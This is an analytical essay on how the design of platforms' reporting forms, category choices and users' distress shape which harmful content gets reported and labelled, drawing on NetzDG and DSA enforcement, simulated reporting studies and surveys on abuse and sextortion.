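HIIG gives 241,827 for YouTube, which looks like a typo. The 27.1% share fits a total of about 215,000, which is also the number in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*.

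Twitter received 155 times as many complaints as Facebook. The German justice ministry blamed Facebook's low number on a complicated, hard-to-find form, according to the NYU Stern Center. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted the same pattern in the next set of reports, with only 1,048 reported offences at Facebook. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook for failing to meet the law's transparency requirements, and the legal magazine JUSTICE puts the fine at €2 million. Wagner and colleagues see the case as an early example of a regulator considering interface design in its enforcement.

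We can't attribute the whole 155-fold difference to the position of the form, because people choose whether to use Facebook or Twitter and see different content there. In Ofcom's trial, users were assigned to each version at random, so the groups were otherwise alike. The number of users can't explain the gap, since Facebook is the bigger platform. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives more recent, EU-wide figures of about 262 million monthly users for Facebook and about 65 million for X, as Twitter is now called. But Twitter might have had more public political abuse, or more users who filed complaints in bulk.

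A more serious problem is that Facebook users could also report content under the platform's own rules. A woman who gave up on the NetzDG form could still have reported the same threat through the normal button, and a reviewer could still have seen it. The figure of 1,704 therefore reflects use of the NetzDG form, not how much illegal content people reported. The Counter Extremism Project makes the related criticism that Facebook made NetzDG complaints difficult and preferred to remove content under its own community standards. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the first NetzDG reports, does not treat Facebook's number of complaints as conclusive, because the company had not provided an easily recognisable procedure.

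Twitter's and YouTube's reporting routes had obstacles too. According to HateAid, Twitter warned people making a NetzDG report that inaccurate accusations could get their profile blocked. On YouTube, the optional field for a legal complaint was very easy to miss. Still, both companies received hundreds of thousands of complaints. Either their obstacles mattered less than Facebook's, or something other than the form caused much of the difference in complaint numbers. Those numbers can also change a lot on a single platform. Twitter's had tripled to 811,469 by the second half of 2020, according to JUSTICE.

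The German figures support the view that a separate, hard-to-find form can leave a legal reporting route almost unused, though they don't measure how many reports were lost altogether. The share of complaints that reviewers uphold is also a poor measure of a form's success. Facebook acted on twice as large a share of complaints as Twitter, but Twitter acted on 79 times as many items.

### The European Commission's case against Meta

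The dispute over Facebook's design has started again under the DSA. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not give users a simple way to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a decision.

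The Commission objected to unnecessary steps, additional demands on users, and what it called "dark patterns", deceptive interface designs that it considered confusing and dissuading (quoted in EUbusiness). One official told Agence Europe that the findings rested on hundreds of complaints and that users needed 20 clicks to reach the notification page. An official quoted in heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* said that Meta demanded more information than the DSA requires.

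Ašmane and McNamee, whose click counts from HateAid are consistent with the Commission's, also describe the reporting process. The reporting menu begins with a long list of categories such as hate speech, harassment and bullying. Many things in these categories are illegal, but choosing any category starts a report under the platform's rules. The option to report illegal content appears only after the user scrolls down. It leads to a web form that requires extensive legal information and may offer the option of reporting a breach of the rules instead. Ašmane and McNamee found similar hurdles on YouTube and TikTok, including requests to send the same information again by email and limits on the length of an explanation.

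Using the German version of Facebook's form can require considerable legal knowledge. A screenshot in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) shows a list of offences with their section numbers in the criminal code, including "treasonous forgery" and "forgery of data intended to provide proof". Someone who has received a threat has to recognise it as "threatening the commission of a felony".

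Few survey participants used the legal reporting channel, even in a test where researchers randomly assigned them to simulated reporting flows. The share was 9% in Meta's flow, 11% in X's and 2% in TikTok's, according to Das NETTZ.

The route a user takes matters to the platform. Ašmane and McNamee point out that under the DSA a platform becomes liable for illegal content only if it fails to act after receiving a valid notice. Among other duties, the platform must also confirm that it received a legal notice and tell the user what it decided. The requirement that users explain why something is illegal comes from a court case between L'Oréal and eBay. It is meant to keep a platform from becoming liable merely for knowing in general that its service contains illegal content. That is a good reason to ask users for a short explanation, but not to make the form hard to find.

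Meta disagreed that it had broken the law but kept negotiating (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from the company and made them legally binding. Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to carry them out, according to the Commission's notice, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta thereby avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover, or more than €12 billion by the estimate in *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* (Kitson, 2026).

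The fullest list of the commitments is in EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Between them they address all three kinds of cost that Moynihan and colleagues distinguish:

| What users faced before | What Meta has promised | Main cost it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form | Access within two clicks | Compliance |
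| Unnecessary requirements | Fewer requirements, with the URL and name already filled in for signed-in users | Compliance |
| A demand for a legal explanation | A choice of common categories, such as fraud, scams and illegal goods | Learning |
| Unclear separation between legal notices and reports under Meta's rules | Clear separation of the two | Learning |
| Prompts urging them to consult a lawyer | No emotionally manipulative language | Psychological |

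As EUbusiness describes the commitment, the two clicks only give a user access to the reporting mechanism. Choosing a category and submitting the report will presumably take a few more, though Stanciuc writes that reporting a post will take two.

The commitments don't settle every complaint about Meta's reporting tools. Three days later, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission argued that Meta had failed to give users adequate tools for reporting scam adverts. The Commission wants users to be able to report many suspected scam adverts easily. Even a short reporting process becomes tedious when someone has to repeat it for dozens of adverts.

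### What the change at Meta could reveal

The new design lets researchers see what happens when a very large platform removes friction. They should collect the baseline before Meta changes the forms. Some of this baseline is already public, because the DSA requires platforms to publish figures on legal notices. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of notices each platform says it received, the number of items they concerned, and the actions that followed. It also separates actions based on the law from those based on the platform's own rules.

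For training data, the relevant comparison is the number of different harmful items that reviewers confirm before and after the change. Counting notices would be simpler, but one notice can cover several items, and several notices can concern the same item. The share of notices that Meta upholds could also fall while the number of confirmed items rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta receives notices about 100,000 different items a month and confirms 30% of them, and that after the change it receives notices about 300,000 and confirms 20%. Confirmed items rise from 30,000 to 60,000, even though the average notice has become less reliable.

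Some of those extra 30,000 items would have reached Meta anyway, as reports under its own rules. If that were true of 25,000 of them, reviewers would gain only 5,000 items they would otherwise have missed. Anyone studying the change therefore also needs the number of ordinary reports. If these fall by about as much as legal notices rise, Meta has mostly moved reports from one route to the other.

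Moving reports from one channel to another can still change the labels. In its 2018 NetzDG report, Facebook said it removed content that broke its own standards and might restrict content that broke only a country's law in that country. If Meta still works this way, a legal notice about an obvious threat would usually produce the same label as an ordinary report. The new examples would mostly be posts that are illegal but allowed by Meta's rules.

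A before-and-after comparison also has to rule out other causes, since an election, a wave of scams or news coverage of the new form could increase the number of notices in the same month. Comparing Meta with platforms that kept their old designs would help account for events that affect all of them. Introducing the new flow to a random half of users first would be better still, because it would make the change a trial like Ofcom's but with real content. The published commitments don't require Meta to do this.

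Even a random rollout would test the whole package at once. If notices tripled, nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the shorter route, the pre-filled fields or dropping the advice to consult a lawyer. Meta could find out by introducing the changes separately. It could also check its own logs to see how many people open the form, at which screen they leave, and whether this differs by language or type of harm. The public figures count only submitted notices, so they can't show the completion rate. Stanciuc notes that the Commission's separate findings about researchers' access to Meta's data remain unresolved, so outside researchers may struggle to get the logs.

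According to *From Reports to Reality* (2025), the NetzDG reports drew criticism for incomplete information and for categories that differed between companies, and the DSA's common reporting templates should reduce both problems. But Meta's users will now choose from common categories instead of giving a legal explanation, so an apparent rise in fraud there could partly reflect a new way of sorting the same user reports. To check this, researchers could have reviewers sort random samples of reported items from before and after the change into one fixed set of categories.

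That check would also show whether the new flow makes the data more balanced. The named examples of the new categories include fraud, scams and illegal goods. If reports of fraud increase tenfold because the option is easy to recognise, while reports of threats only double, Meta will have more examples of both, but its training set will be skewed further towards fraud.

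## What happens when people must choose a category?

The category step varies between platforms. Shim and Jhaver note that Instagram makes users name the type of violation, Facebook adds a link to its rules, and YouTube provides a text box for an explanation. The user's answer can help a company send the report to the right reviewer.

But requiring people to choose a category can also damage the training data. Some people give up, so the item never gets a label. Others choose a category that doesn't fit, and a harmful item may then get a wrong label, which can be worse than none. And if the form has no category for a harm, no user can report it accurately.

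### The German simulation

The best evidence on wrong choices comes from the simulated reporting flows in the survey by Das NETTZ. Each participant saw an insult, a threat, a racist comment or similar content that courts had classified as criminal. The researchers asked them to report it through a randomly assigned copy of the flow used by Meta, TikTok or X. The copies kept the structure of the real flows but not their appearance, and participants could stop at any point.

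The researchers counted a category as correct if the participant's first two choices fit the content under either the platform's rules or the law. Reporting a racist comment as fraud, for example, was incorrect and ended the simulation.

| Flow | Chose a correct category | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 61% | 3% |
| TikTok | 75% | 6% |
| X | 82% | 9% |
| All participants | 73% | 6% |

Meta's flow lost the fewest people but produced the most wrong categories, while X's did the opposite. X's flow still produced more usable reports, so a company that compared the two by completion rate alone would pick the worse design. At least 73% of X's users finished a correctly categorised report, even assuming that everyone who gave up had first chosen a correct category. For Meta, the share was at most 61%.

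It isn't clear why X's flow was more accurate. X makes users decide at the start whether they are reporting illegal content or a breach of its rules, and Das NETTZ suggests that accuracy may be connected to how often people used the legal route. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because TikTok's users rarely used the legal route and still classified content more accurately than Meta's. *Too Difficult to Report* (Schmid, Böswald and Jost, 2026), a journal article on the same experiment, also reports that people misclassified content more often on the legal route. The wording and number of the categories are more plausible causes, particularly since a shorter list helped in Ofcom's trial, but the German researchers did not vary them separately.

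Error rates on real platforms could be higher or lower than in the survey. Participants were acting out a report, and some may have clicked carelessly. But they had just rated how aggressive and dangerous the content was, which gave them more time to think about it than most people take.

Companies are unlikely to discover these errors by asking users whether the form is clear, because someone who has chosen the wrong category usually has no reason to suspect it. In the same survey, 64% agreed that the categories were easy to understand, and over 70% said they found the process easy to navigate.

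### Giving up on legal notices

Abandonment depended more on the reporting route than on the platform. Participants abandoned 27% of legal notices, compared with 4% of reports under platform rules. Of the 117 people who gave up on either route, 32% said they no longer knew how to continue, and about a quarter felt overwhelmed by the options.

Judging from the published percentages, roughly 150 participants chose the legal route and about 40 of them (27%) gave up. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 34%, which is still far above 4%. Legal notices made up less than a tenth of all reports in the simulation but about a third of the abandoned ones.

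Participants chose their own route, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the legal form's effect. Those who picked the legal route may have been unusually determined, in which case the gap understates how much the form discourages people. They may also have been confused before they reached the form. One man whom Das NETTZ interviewed said he would have chosen the illegal-content option only if none of the platform's own categories had fitted. A statistical model that adjusted for age, education and several other characteristics still linked the legal route to much more abandonment, but it couldn't adjust for such confusion. Randomly assigning people to a route would have isolated the form's effect.

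More people probably give up on real legal forms than on the simulated ones, which for data protection reasons left out the steps where users enter their real name and give consent. The overall dropout rate of 6% is probably also too low, because the simulation stopped anyone who chose an unrelated category, so those people could not give up on a later screen.

Women were more likely than men to abandon a report, while age, education, migration background and political views made no significant difference. If this also happens on real platforms, users will abandon reports of abuse aimed mainly at women more often at this stage than reports of other abuse.

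### Why the right category is hard to find

Even specialists struggle with the categories. For *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025) held 12 interviews with 15 regulators, lawyers and other professionals who deal with reports. They showed the interviewees diagrams of Facebook's and TikTok's reporting flows as of May 2024. The experts pointed out that the legal categories overlapped with one another and with the platforms' own rules. One regulator said that deciding whether something breaks criminal law was "so tough also for us lawyers". None of the experts, including the regulators, had known that Facebook shows different legal forms in different EU countries.

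Several of these experts help users whose reports have failed, so they may overestimate how much trouble the average user has. Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview ordinary users. But anyone can read the forms and see that the categories overlap.

Sekwenz and colleagues expect many users to "satisfice", or take the first option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. Interviews by Das NETTZ support this. Twenty people thought aloud while they reported a comment on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, and most chose one of the first platform categories without reaching the option for illegal content. A 26-year-old said that in case of doubt "you just click 'Other'", and that it might not matter which category you click. Das NETTZ did not measure in its large survey how often people settle for a category this way.

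People who choose the first option that seems good enough (satisficing) are more likely to choose the wrong one because categories that sound as if they cover illegal content often come before the actual option for it. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes further obstacles on YouTube and X. YouTube makes people who choose "legal issue" confirm their choice several times. X requires them to select the territory whose laws the content violates, and the list includes both individual member states and "In the EU", so someone in Berlin who has received a threat could reasonably choose Germany or "In the EU".

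Some users also don't see classification as their job. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed said flagging was "just to bring attention to review it", and a participant in the German study thought that someone "at the next level up" should work out the offence. This division of labour is sensible, and it means that engineers should treat the user's category as a hint about the content and leave the label to the reviewer.

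Comparing Facebook's national reporting forms could show how much the category step matters. Sekwenz and colleagues found four versions, for France, Germany, Austria and the remaining EU member states, and Das NETTZ notes that users in some countries get an open text field instead of categories. Meta could compare how many people finish each version and how many of their reports reviewers confirm. Because countries differ in other ways, the comparison would be most informative when Meta changes the form in one country and leaves the others unchanged.

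### When the route decides the outcome

The category a person chooses can also determine which standard a company applies to the report. The German legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that platforms could have handled every report under the DSA's standards for legal notices. Instead, all the major platforms keep legal notices strictly separate from reports made under their own rules.

The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es tested whether the category chosen for a report affects what Meta removes. It had uncovered Facebook pages that posed as public transport services in 47 Spanish cities to steal people's card details. In *We flagged 58 fraudulent Facebook posts to Meta using DSA mechanisms* (2025), Maldita.es explains that it reported half of the posts as illegal and half as breaches of Meta's fraud rules. A week later, Meta had removed 6.8% of the posts reported as illegal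 and 17% of the others.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The article is inconsistent about whether 58 is the total or the number sent by the legal route. The percentages fit either 2 removals against 5 or 4 against 10, and chance could easily produce either difference.

Whenever Meta answered a legal notice, it first decided to leave the post up, and it removed a few posts only after Maldita.es appealed. Most users probably wouldn't appeal. If Meta stored those first decisions as labels, all of these scams would have entered the training data as examples of acceptable content.

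Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much cleaner test on X, described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They used AI to create nude images of five women who do not exist, and checked that the images did not resemble any real person. They posted each image ten times, from ten new accounts. For each image, they reported five posts as non-consensual nudity and five as copyright violations, making 25 reports of each kind. The copyright reports were made under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that requires platforms to remove copied work promptly after a valid notice.

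| | Reported as copyright violation | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20 hours | No removals |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The two sets of reports differed in other ways too. Li and colleagues had to write a longer message for the copyright form, because X had asked for more information when they tried a short one in a pilot. The nudity form required official identification, so a failed identity check might explain some of the inaction, although X never replied to those reports. X tended to remove all the images of one woman within minutes of each other, which suggests that it made about five decisions rather than 25. But even with only five independent decisions in each group, the chance that all the removals would be in the copyright group by luck is 1 in 252.

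The less accurate category was therefore better for the person in the picture, but worse for the training data. X would have recorded 25 confirmed copyright violations and no confirmed cases of non-consensual nudity, although all 50 reports concerned the same kind of abuse. A classifier trained on those records to detect non-consensual nudity would have no positive examples, even from the people who chose the accurate category. Copyright also normally belongs to the photographer, so a person could report a selfie this way but not a picture that an ex-partner took.

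The audit describes X in 2024, before the law changed. On 19 May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act began requiring platforms to have a system that removes non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid report. Platforms can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026). X now has a strong reason to act on the nudity reports it used to ignore, and users have less reason to disguise them as copyright claims.

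Legal reports did better on X but, if anything, worse on Facebook, so calling a report "legal" does not by itself lead to a faster or better decision. One likely reason for the difference is how much the company has to judge for itself. A copyright notice includes a link to the original work and a signed statement of ownership, while a DSA notice may require the reviewer to decide whether a post breaks Spanish advertising law.

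### Harms without a category

A form can also lack a category that users need. Béjar testified in 2023 that neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances. Instagram's survey had already shown that many young teenagers received such advances. Béjar wrote that platforms often force people to "mischaracterize their experience" to fit the available categories.

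A 14-year-old in that position could report the conversation as bullying or spam, or not report it. Whichever she chose, the company would have no record of a user reporting an unwanted sexual advance. Someone counting reports by category would find none and might conclude that the problem was rare. The category may then stay missing, since a company is unlikely to add one for a problem it thinks is rare.

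Béjar's earlier work at Facebook suggests that better categories can change this. His team worked with teenagers to develop options in the words teenagers used. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the flow rose from 11% in an early version to 82% in a later one, even though the later version had more steps. The team changed several things at once, including the help it offered, so the increase can't be credited to the categories alone. Still, the result suggests that additional questions don't always add friction, and that letting people describe what happened may encourage them to continue.

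The gaps may extend to the most serious harms. A lawsuit described by The Daily Beast alleges that an employee told Instagram it had no simple way to report child sexual abuse material, and that the company dismissed the problem as too difficult to solve. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), California now requires large platforms to provide a "reasonably accessible" way to report such material and a "prominent" way to report cyberbullying.

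An "other" option keeps reports from being lost but can hide what they are about. Of 2,089 orders from national authorities to act against illegal content on Facebook, Meta (2024) listed 1,801 (86%) under "Other" and 32 under hate speech. Meta notes that the orders in "Other" most commonly led to removals under its hate speech standard or another of its named rules. These were official orders, not user reports, and Meta may have done the sorting itself. They still show that a report's category can differ greatly from the rule a reviewer eventually applies. Anyone who used the category field to find hate speech would have missed most of what Meta removed as hate speech.

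A company can also narrow a rule but leave its category on the form. Meta relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, and HateAid found that illegal posts comparable to those Meta had removed in 2024 stayed up in 2025. After a first report, Facebook removed 65% of the items that HateAid submitted in 2024 but only 41% in 2025. On Instagram, however, the rate rose from 29% to 40%, so the new rules can't explain everything. HateAid's lawyers had vetted every item, but the sample was not representative. Where a narrower rule does apply, reports that would once have produced positive examples now produce examples of "no violation", even though users see the same form and choose the same category.

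### How a wrong category becomes a wrong label

The damage from a wrong category depends on what the reviewer checks. This table uses invented examples in which reviewers never make mistakes.

| Reported content | Category the user chose | Label if the reviewer checks only that category | Label if the reviewer checks every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Threats | Threat | Threat |
| Threat | Spam | No violation | Threat |
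| Deepfake nude | Copyright | Copyright violation | Copyright violation and non-consensual nudity |
| Unwanted sexual advance, with no category for it | Bullying | No violation | Sexual harassment, if a rule covers it |

At least one company checks more broadly in some cases. Meta (2023) says that when a national authority orders it to act on a post, it first reviews the post against its Community Standards and other relevant policies. This doesn't show how Meta treats reports from users. The third column shows the worst case, in which reviewers look only at the category a user selects. No platform discussed here has said that its reviewers do this.

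In that case the error rates from the German simulation would do serious harm. Suppose users report 1,000 threats and choose a correct category 61% of the time, as they did in Meta's simulated flow. Reviewers who checked only the chosen category would label 610 of them as threats and 390 as "no violation". A classifier that estimates probabilities well would learn to give such messages a score of about 0.61, because that is how often they carry the label:

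P(labelled a threat | the message is a threat) = P(correct category) = 0.61

If the service blocked only messages that scored above 0.8, it would block none of these threats. With the 82% accuracy of X's flow, it would block them by a small margin.

Abandonment does much less damage in this example. If 390 people had given up, and the threats they didn't report were typical of the rest, the classifier would still learn to recognize threats from the remaining 610, all correctly labeled. But if engineers treat every unreported message as harmless instead of leaving it out of the training data, abandoned reports also become wrong labels.

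Wrong categories would also distort the balance between harms, because some harms are harder to classify than others. Most people would probably file "I will kill you" under threats, but a former partner's repeated messages about where the recipient parks her car could end up under harassment, privacy, spam or "other". Even with perfect reviewers, the classifier would then learn to score veiled threats lower than explicit ones.

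Having reviewers check every rule would prevent most of these errors, but it takes longer. A language model could also suggest or correct the category. A quicker remedy is to record exactly what the reviewer decided. If a user reports a threat as spam and the reviewer finds no spam, "not spam" is an accurate label. The mistake happens when the company stores it as "no violation" and engineers later use the threat as an example of harmless content. Keeping the narrower label would not recover the missed threat, but it would prevent the report from training the classifier to treat threats as harmless.

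The category a user chooses sometimes contains information that the content does not, so companies can't solve the problem by ignoring it. X allows consensual adult nudity, and a nude picture posted without consent can look the same as one posted with it. The reporter's own statement may be the reviewer's only evidence that she didn't consent, and she can make that statement only if the form lets her.

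## How does distress change what gets reported?

Distress can make people more or less likely to report harm. A woman who has received a threat has more reason to report it than a stranger scrolling past. But reporting is also harder and riskier for her, because she has to reread the threat and explain it to a company, and she might provoke the man who sent it.

### Do targets report more than bystanders?

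*Lauter Hass* (Bernhard and Ickstadt, 2024), a German survey of online hate, is the usual evidence that people affected by such hate are more likely to report it. In the survey, 74% of the people affected had reported some online hate, compared with 34% of all respondents.

This gap overstates the effect of being a target, because the 34% includes people who had never seen any hate to report. Only about half of the more than 3,000 respondents had noticed any. Out of every 100 respondents, 15 said hate had affected them personally, and about 11 of those had reported some. That leaves about 23 bystanders who had reported hate, out of roughly 35 who had noticed it. By this estimate, which is rough because "about half" is a rounded figure, two-thirds of bystanders who noticed hate had reported it at least once, not far below the 74% for people affected. The affected group had probably also had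 more chances to report, so the survey is weak evidence that targets are more willing to report any given incident.

The affected group also left out many people who had experienced abuse. When the researchers asked about specific experiences such as insults, threats and unsolicited nude pictures, 24% of respondents said at least one had happened to them often, but only 15% described themselves as affected by hate. The difference was especially large among younger users, who seem to accept some of this abuse as normal. People who think a threat is normal are presumably less likely to report it.

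A much smaller survey suggests a lower reporting rate. In 2022 the British online safety charity SWGfL surveyed about 150 people who had experienced online abuse. Only one in three victims reports the abuse to moderators, and one in four never reports it to anybody, according to Hakimi (2025), in *Tools for Reporting Online Violence Are Broken. Here's How to Fix Them*. The sample is small, and Hakimi has an interest in the problem because she runs a non-profit that helps people report threats. Still, the difference is a good reason not to treat 74% as the reporting rate for victims in general.

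### What reporting costs the target

The writers' organisation PEN America and the technology non-profit Meedan held 21 interviews with writers, journalists, activists and other experts between 2021 and 2023 for PEN America's report *Shouting into the Void*. The report focuses on people who are attacked because of their identity or profession, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

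These people had more reporting to do as the abuse grew, because most platforms made them report comments one at a time, even when there were hundreds. Corry Will, who makes educational science videos, stopped reporting when he faced a large wave of harassment and restricted the accounts instead. A wave like that may still produce more reports than a single insult would, but people will report a smaller share of the abuse.

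Reporting can also make people feel more helpless. Claudia Lo, a researcher at Wikimedia, said that "rather than giving people a sense of agency, it compounds the problem." Natalie Wynn, who runs a YouTube channel, described being unsure whether a comment calling a trans woman a man was hate speech or harassment, and said she just blocks the person. She may not have needed to decide, because Meta and TikTok told PEN America that they check reported content against all their rules, whichever category the user picks. PEN America could not verify this, and its interviewees seemed unaware of it.

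Some people fear that the abuser will find out they reported. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Stanford, filed a copyright complaint to stop harassers using photographs of her baby. Twitter alerted the harassers and gave them her private information. In the test with AI-generated nudes, copyright complaints were the reports that X acted on within a day, so the type of report that gets the fastest response may also expose the victim. Platforms promise anonymity for some reports, but often only in their help pages, where a frightened person halfway through a form won't see it. People may also worry about getting into trouble themselves. Participants interviewed by Das NETTZ said they would abandon a report if they feared legal consequences for making a false one.

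Others don't report abuse because they fear losing evidence. Leigh Honeywell, who runs a personal security company, told PEN America that people worry a platform will delete the abuse before they can show it to the police or a court. This could keep some of the most serious cases out of the training data.

People who have to explain why a message frightened them also need somewhere to do it. In 2025 an Australian team examined the reporting screens of 28 widely used platforms. RMIT Digital Ethnography Research Centre's *Digital harms victims rarely report abuse and harassment* found no links to support, no room for personal testimony and no links to the relevant rules. The finding about testimony is probably too broad, since PEN America found that Twitter and YouTube sometimes let users add context. Because the team studied screens rather than users, it can't show that adding support links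 would lead more victims to report.

### Blocking, leaving or telling someone else

The American child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,003 minors aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) gives their responses to what it calls online sexual interactions, which include sexual solicitation:

| Response | Share of minors who had such an interaction |
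|---|---|
| Blocked the person | 75% |
| Reported the person to the platform | 53% |
| Told a friend, parent or other trusted adult | 46% |
| Turned to no one for support | 20% |

Minors could give more than one answer, and many both blocked and reported. In total, 87% blocked, reported or muted the person, so between 22% and 34% blocked someone without reporting anyone.

Blocking works at once for a child and doesn't depend on a reviewer agreeing. A 14-year-old boy said that blocking stops the person from contacting you, but reporting makes you a snitch. However, the company can't easily tell why a user blocked someone. As Béjar pointed out, someone may block a friend who is being annoying for a day or an adult who is trying to groom them. Unless the user gives a reason, engineers can't safely treat the block as a label.

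The sender's identity also affects reporting. If a user made them feel unsafe, 67% of minors said they would be more likely to report someone they knew only online, but just 40% said so about someone they knew offline. These are predictions, and people in Ofcom's trial reported far less than they said they would. But the answers fit Internet Matters' finding that children had reported bullying by strangers more often than bullying by people they knew. Anonymity was the most popular assurance, and 79% of the minors said it would make them more likely to report.

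Adults also leave platforms. Among people affected by hate in the German survey, 46% had stopped using, deactivated or deleted a profile, and 82% had blocked or muted someone. Many had presumably reported the abuse first, but people who leave a platform stop sending it reports. Hate had affected 36% of bisexual and 28% of gay respondents, compared with 13% of heterosexual ones. If people from the most heavily targeted groups leave, the platform loses the users best at recognising that abuse. Some of the abuse aimed at them also stops when they leave, so it's hard to say how much this skews the data.

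### Shame and sextortion

Sextortion means threatening to expose sexual images of someone unless that person meets a demand. In an early survey of victims by the University of New Hampshire, only one in five had reported it to the website or app, and 16% had gone to the police. Many said shame, embarrassment or self-blame had kept them from reporting it.

Shame deters victims from some reporting routes more than others. According to the anti-pornography group Fight the New Drug, 84% of victims in one survey who had not told anyone said shame had stopped them telling family or friends, and 64% said it had stopped them telling the police. Filling in a platform's form is probably less embarrassing than telling a relative, but 52% said shame had stopped them reporting to a platform.

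Some of the shame reflects how others react. In Thorn's survey, 35% of minors put all or most of the blame for a leaked nude on the person in the picture. Among those who had told no one about an online sexual interaction, 45% gave embarrassment and fear of judgement as a reason, up from 17% in 2020. Fewer than 100 minors answered this question, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

But shame may sometimes go along with more reporting. *What Predicts Law Enforcement Reporting Among Male Sextortion Victims?* used survey data from 222 men and boys. Those who felt guilt, shame or embarrassment were more likely to have gone to the police, while those with a depressed mood were less likely. The study can't show that shame caused anyone to report, because the embarrassment could have come from describing the pictures to a police officer. The results also concern only reports to the police,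 and reporting through a platform's form may work differently. Still, they suggest that "distress" is too broad a category, because an emotion that makes someone want the threat to stop can have the opposite effect from one that leaves them unable to act.

The sextortion cases that people report also differ from those they describe in surveys. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion and Young People* (2025), which surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, found that 19% of teenage boys and 21% of teenage girls had experienced sextortion. Yet boys made 98% of the 394 sextortion reports that the British service Report Remove received in 2025, according to The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026). In the US, Thorn's *Financial sextortion* found that boys aged 14 to 17 were 90% of the victims it could identify in a recent surge of reports to the national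 clearinghouse for child exploitation.

Girls may be less willing to report, or the two kinds of data may cover different crimes. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. The American surge consists mainly of demands for money, whereas the survey counted any threat to share a sexual image, and 36% of the victims it counted knew the perpetrator offline. Either way, a classifier trained on these reports would get many examples of strangers demanding payment from boys and few of former boyfriends demanding more pictures from girls.

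### Who could report it

Distress reduces the data most when nobody else can report the harm.

| Who could report it | Example | What happens if distress stops the target reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Many bystanders | A racist comment under a popular post | Someone else will probably report it |
| Only the target | A sexual demand in a private message | The platform receives no report |
| Nobody who wants to | A user searches for self-harm content and finds it | There was no report to lose |

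A platform's rules can limit whose reports count. Meta told PEN America that it acts on some kinds of bullying, such as unwanted manipulated images, only if the target reports them. This protects people from well-meaning strangers who misread a joke between friends. But it also means that hundreds of people could report a cruel edited picture of a girl and Meta wouldn't act unless she reported it herself. PEN America recommends letting users authorise a friend to report for them, so the target wouldn't have to read the abuse again.

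Bystanders may be unwilling to get involved. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 16% of minors had seen a nude picture of another young person shared without consent. One 17-year-old boy said he felt numb for a few seconds and then deleted it. Someone in his position may also fear getting in trouble for having had the picture.

Self-harm content can fall into more than one row of the table. If a teenager posts publicly about hurting herself, a worried friend can report the post. If she looks for such posts because she wants to see them, she has no reason to report what she finds, and nobody else knows she is looking. A shorter reporting form would not help in the second case, so the company has to find examples another way, such as sampling search results or asking specialists to write test cases.

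### Distress that the content doesn't show

Even when a distressed person completes a report, the reviewer may see nothing wrong. Béjar testified that well over 90% of reported issues broke no rule, and that in half of the cases teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to outsiders. These figures are old, and he didn't explain in his testimony how Facebook measured them. They also describe different sets of reports, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

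His team found that about 90% of the people who posted reported content said they had meant it positively or neutrally, 6% said they had known it might upset someone, and 4% said they had wanted to provoke. People have a reason to describe their own motives kindly, but if even half of these answers were honest, much of the reported content would lack the insults and threats that classifiers detect most easily.

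A classifier that reads only the content can't tell apart two identical messages, however many examples it trains on. Take the message "See you at the pool on Saturday". It is ordinary from a friend and frightening from a man whom the recipient has blocked twice. The best score the classifier can give the message is its average risk across all the contexts in which people send it:

P(harm | content) = Σ P(harm | content, context) × P(context | content)

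Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send this message 1,000 times and it is threatening in 10 cases. A perfectly trained classifier scores all 1,000 at 0.01, so the service can either block all of them, including the 990 harmless ones, or block none. More reports would only make the 0.01 estimate more precise.

Context would help reviewers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 messages come from people the recipient had blocked, and 8 of those 20 are threatening. The risk that a message is threatening is then 40% in that group and about 0.2% among the other 980. LinkedIn's harassment detector used this kind of information, but reviewers may not have it. TikTok told PEN America that it doesn't show its moderators previous reports or decisions, because these might bias them. That's a reasonable precaution for a single post, but it makes repeated harassment harder to recognise. A reviewer who misses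 the threat in the pool message will give it the wrong label.

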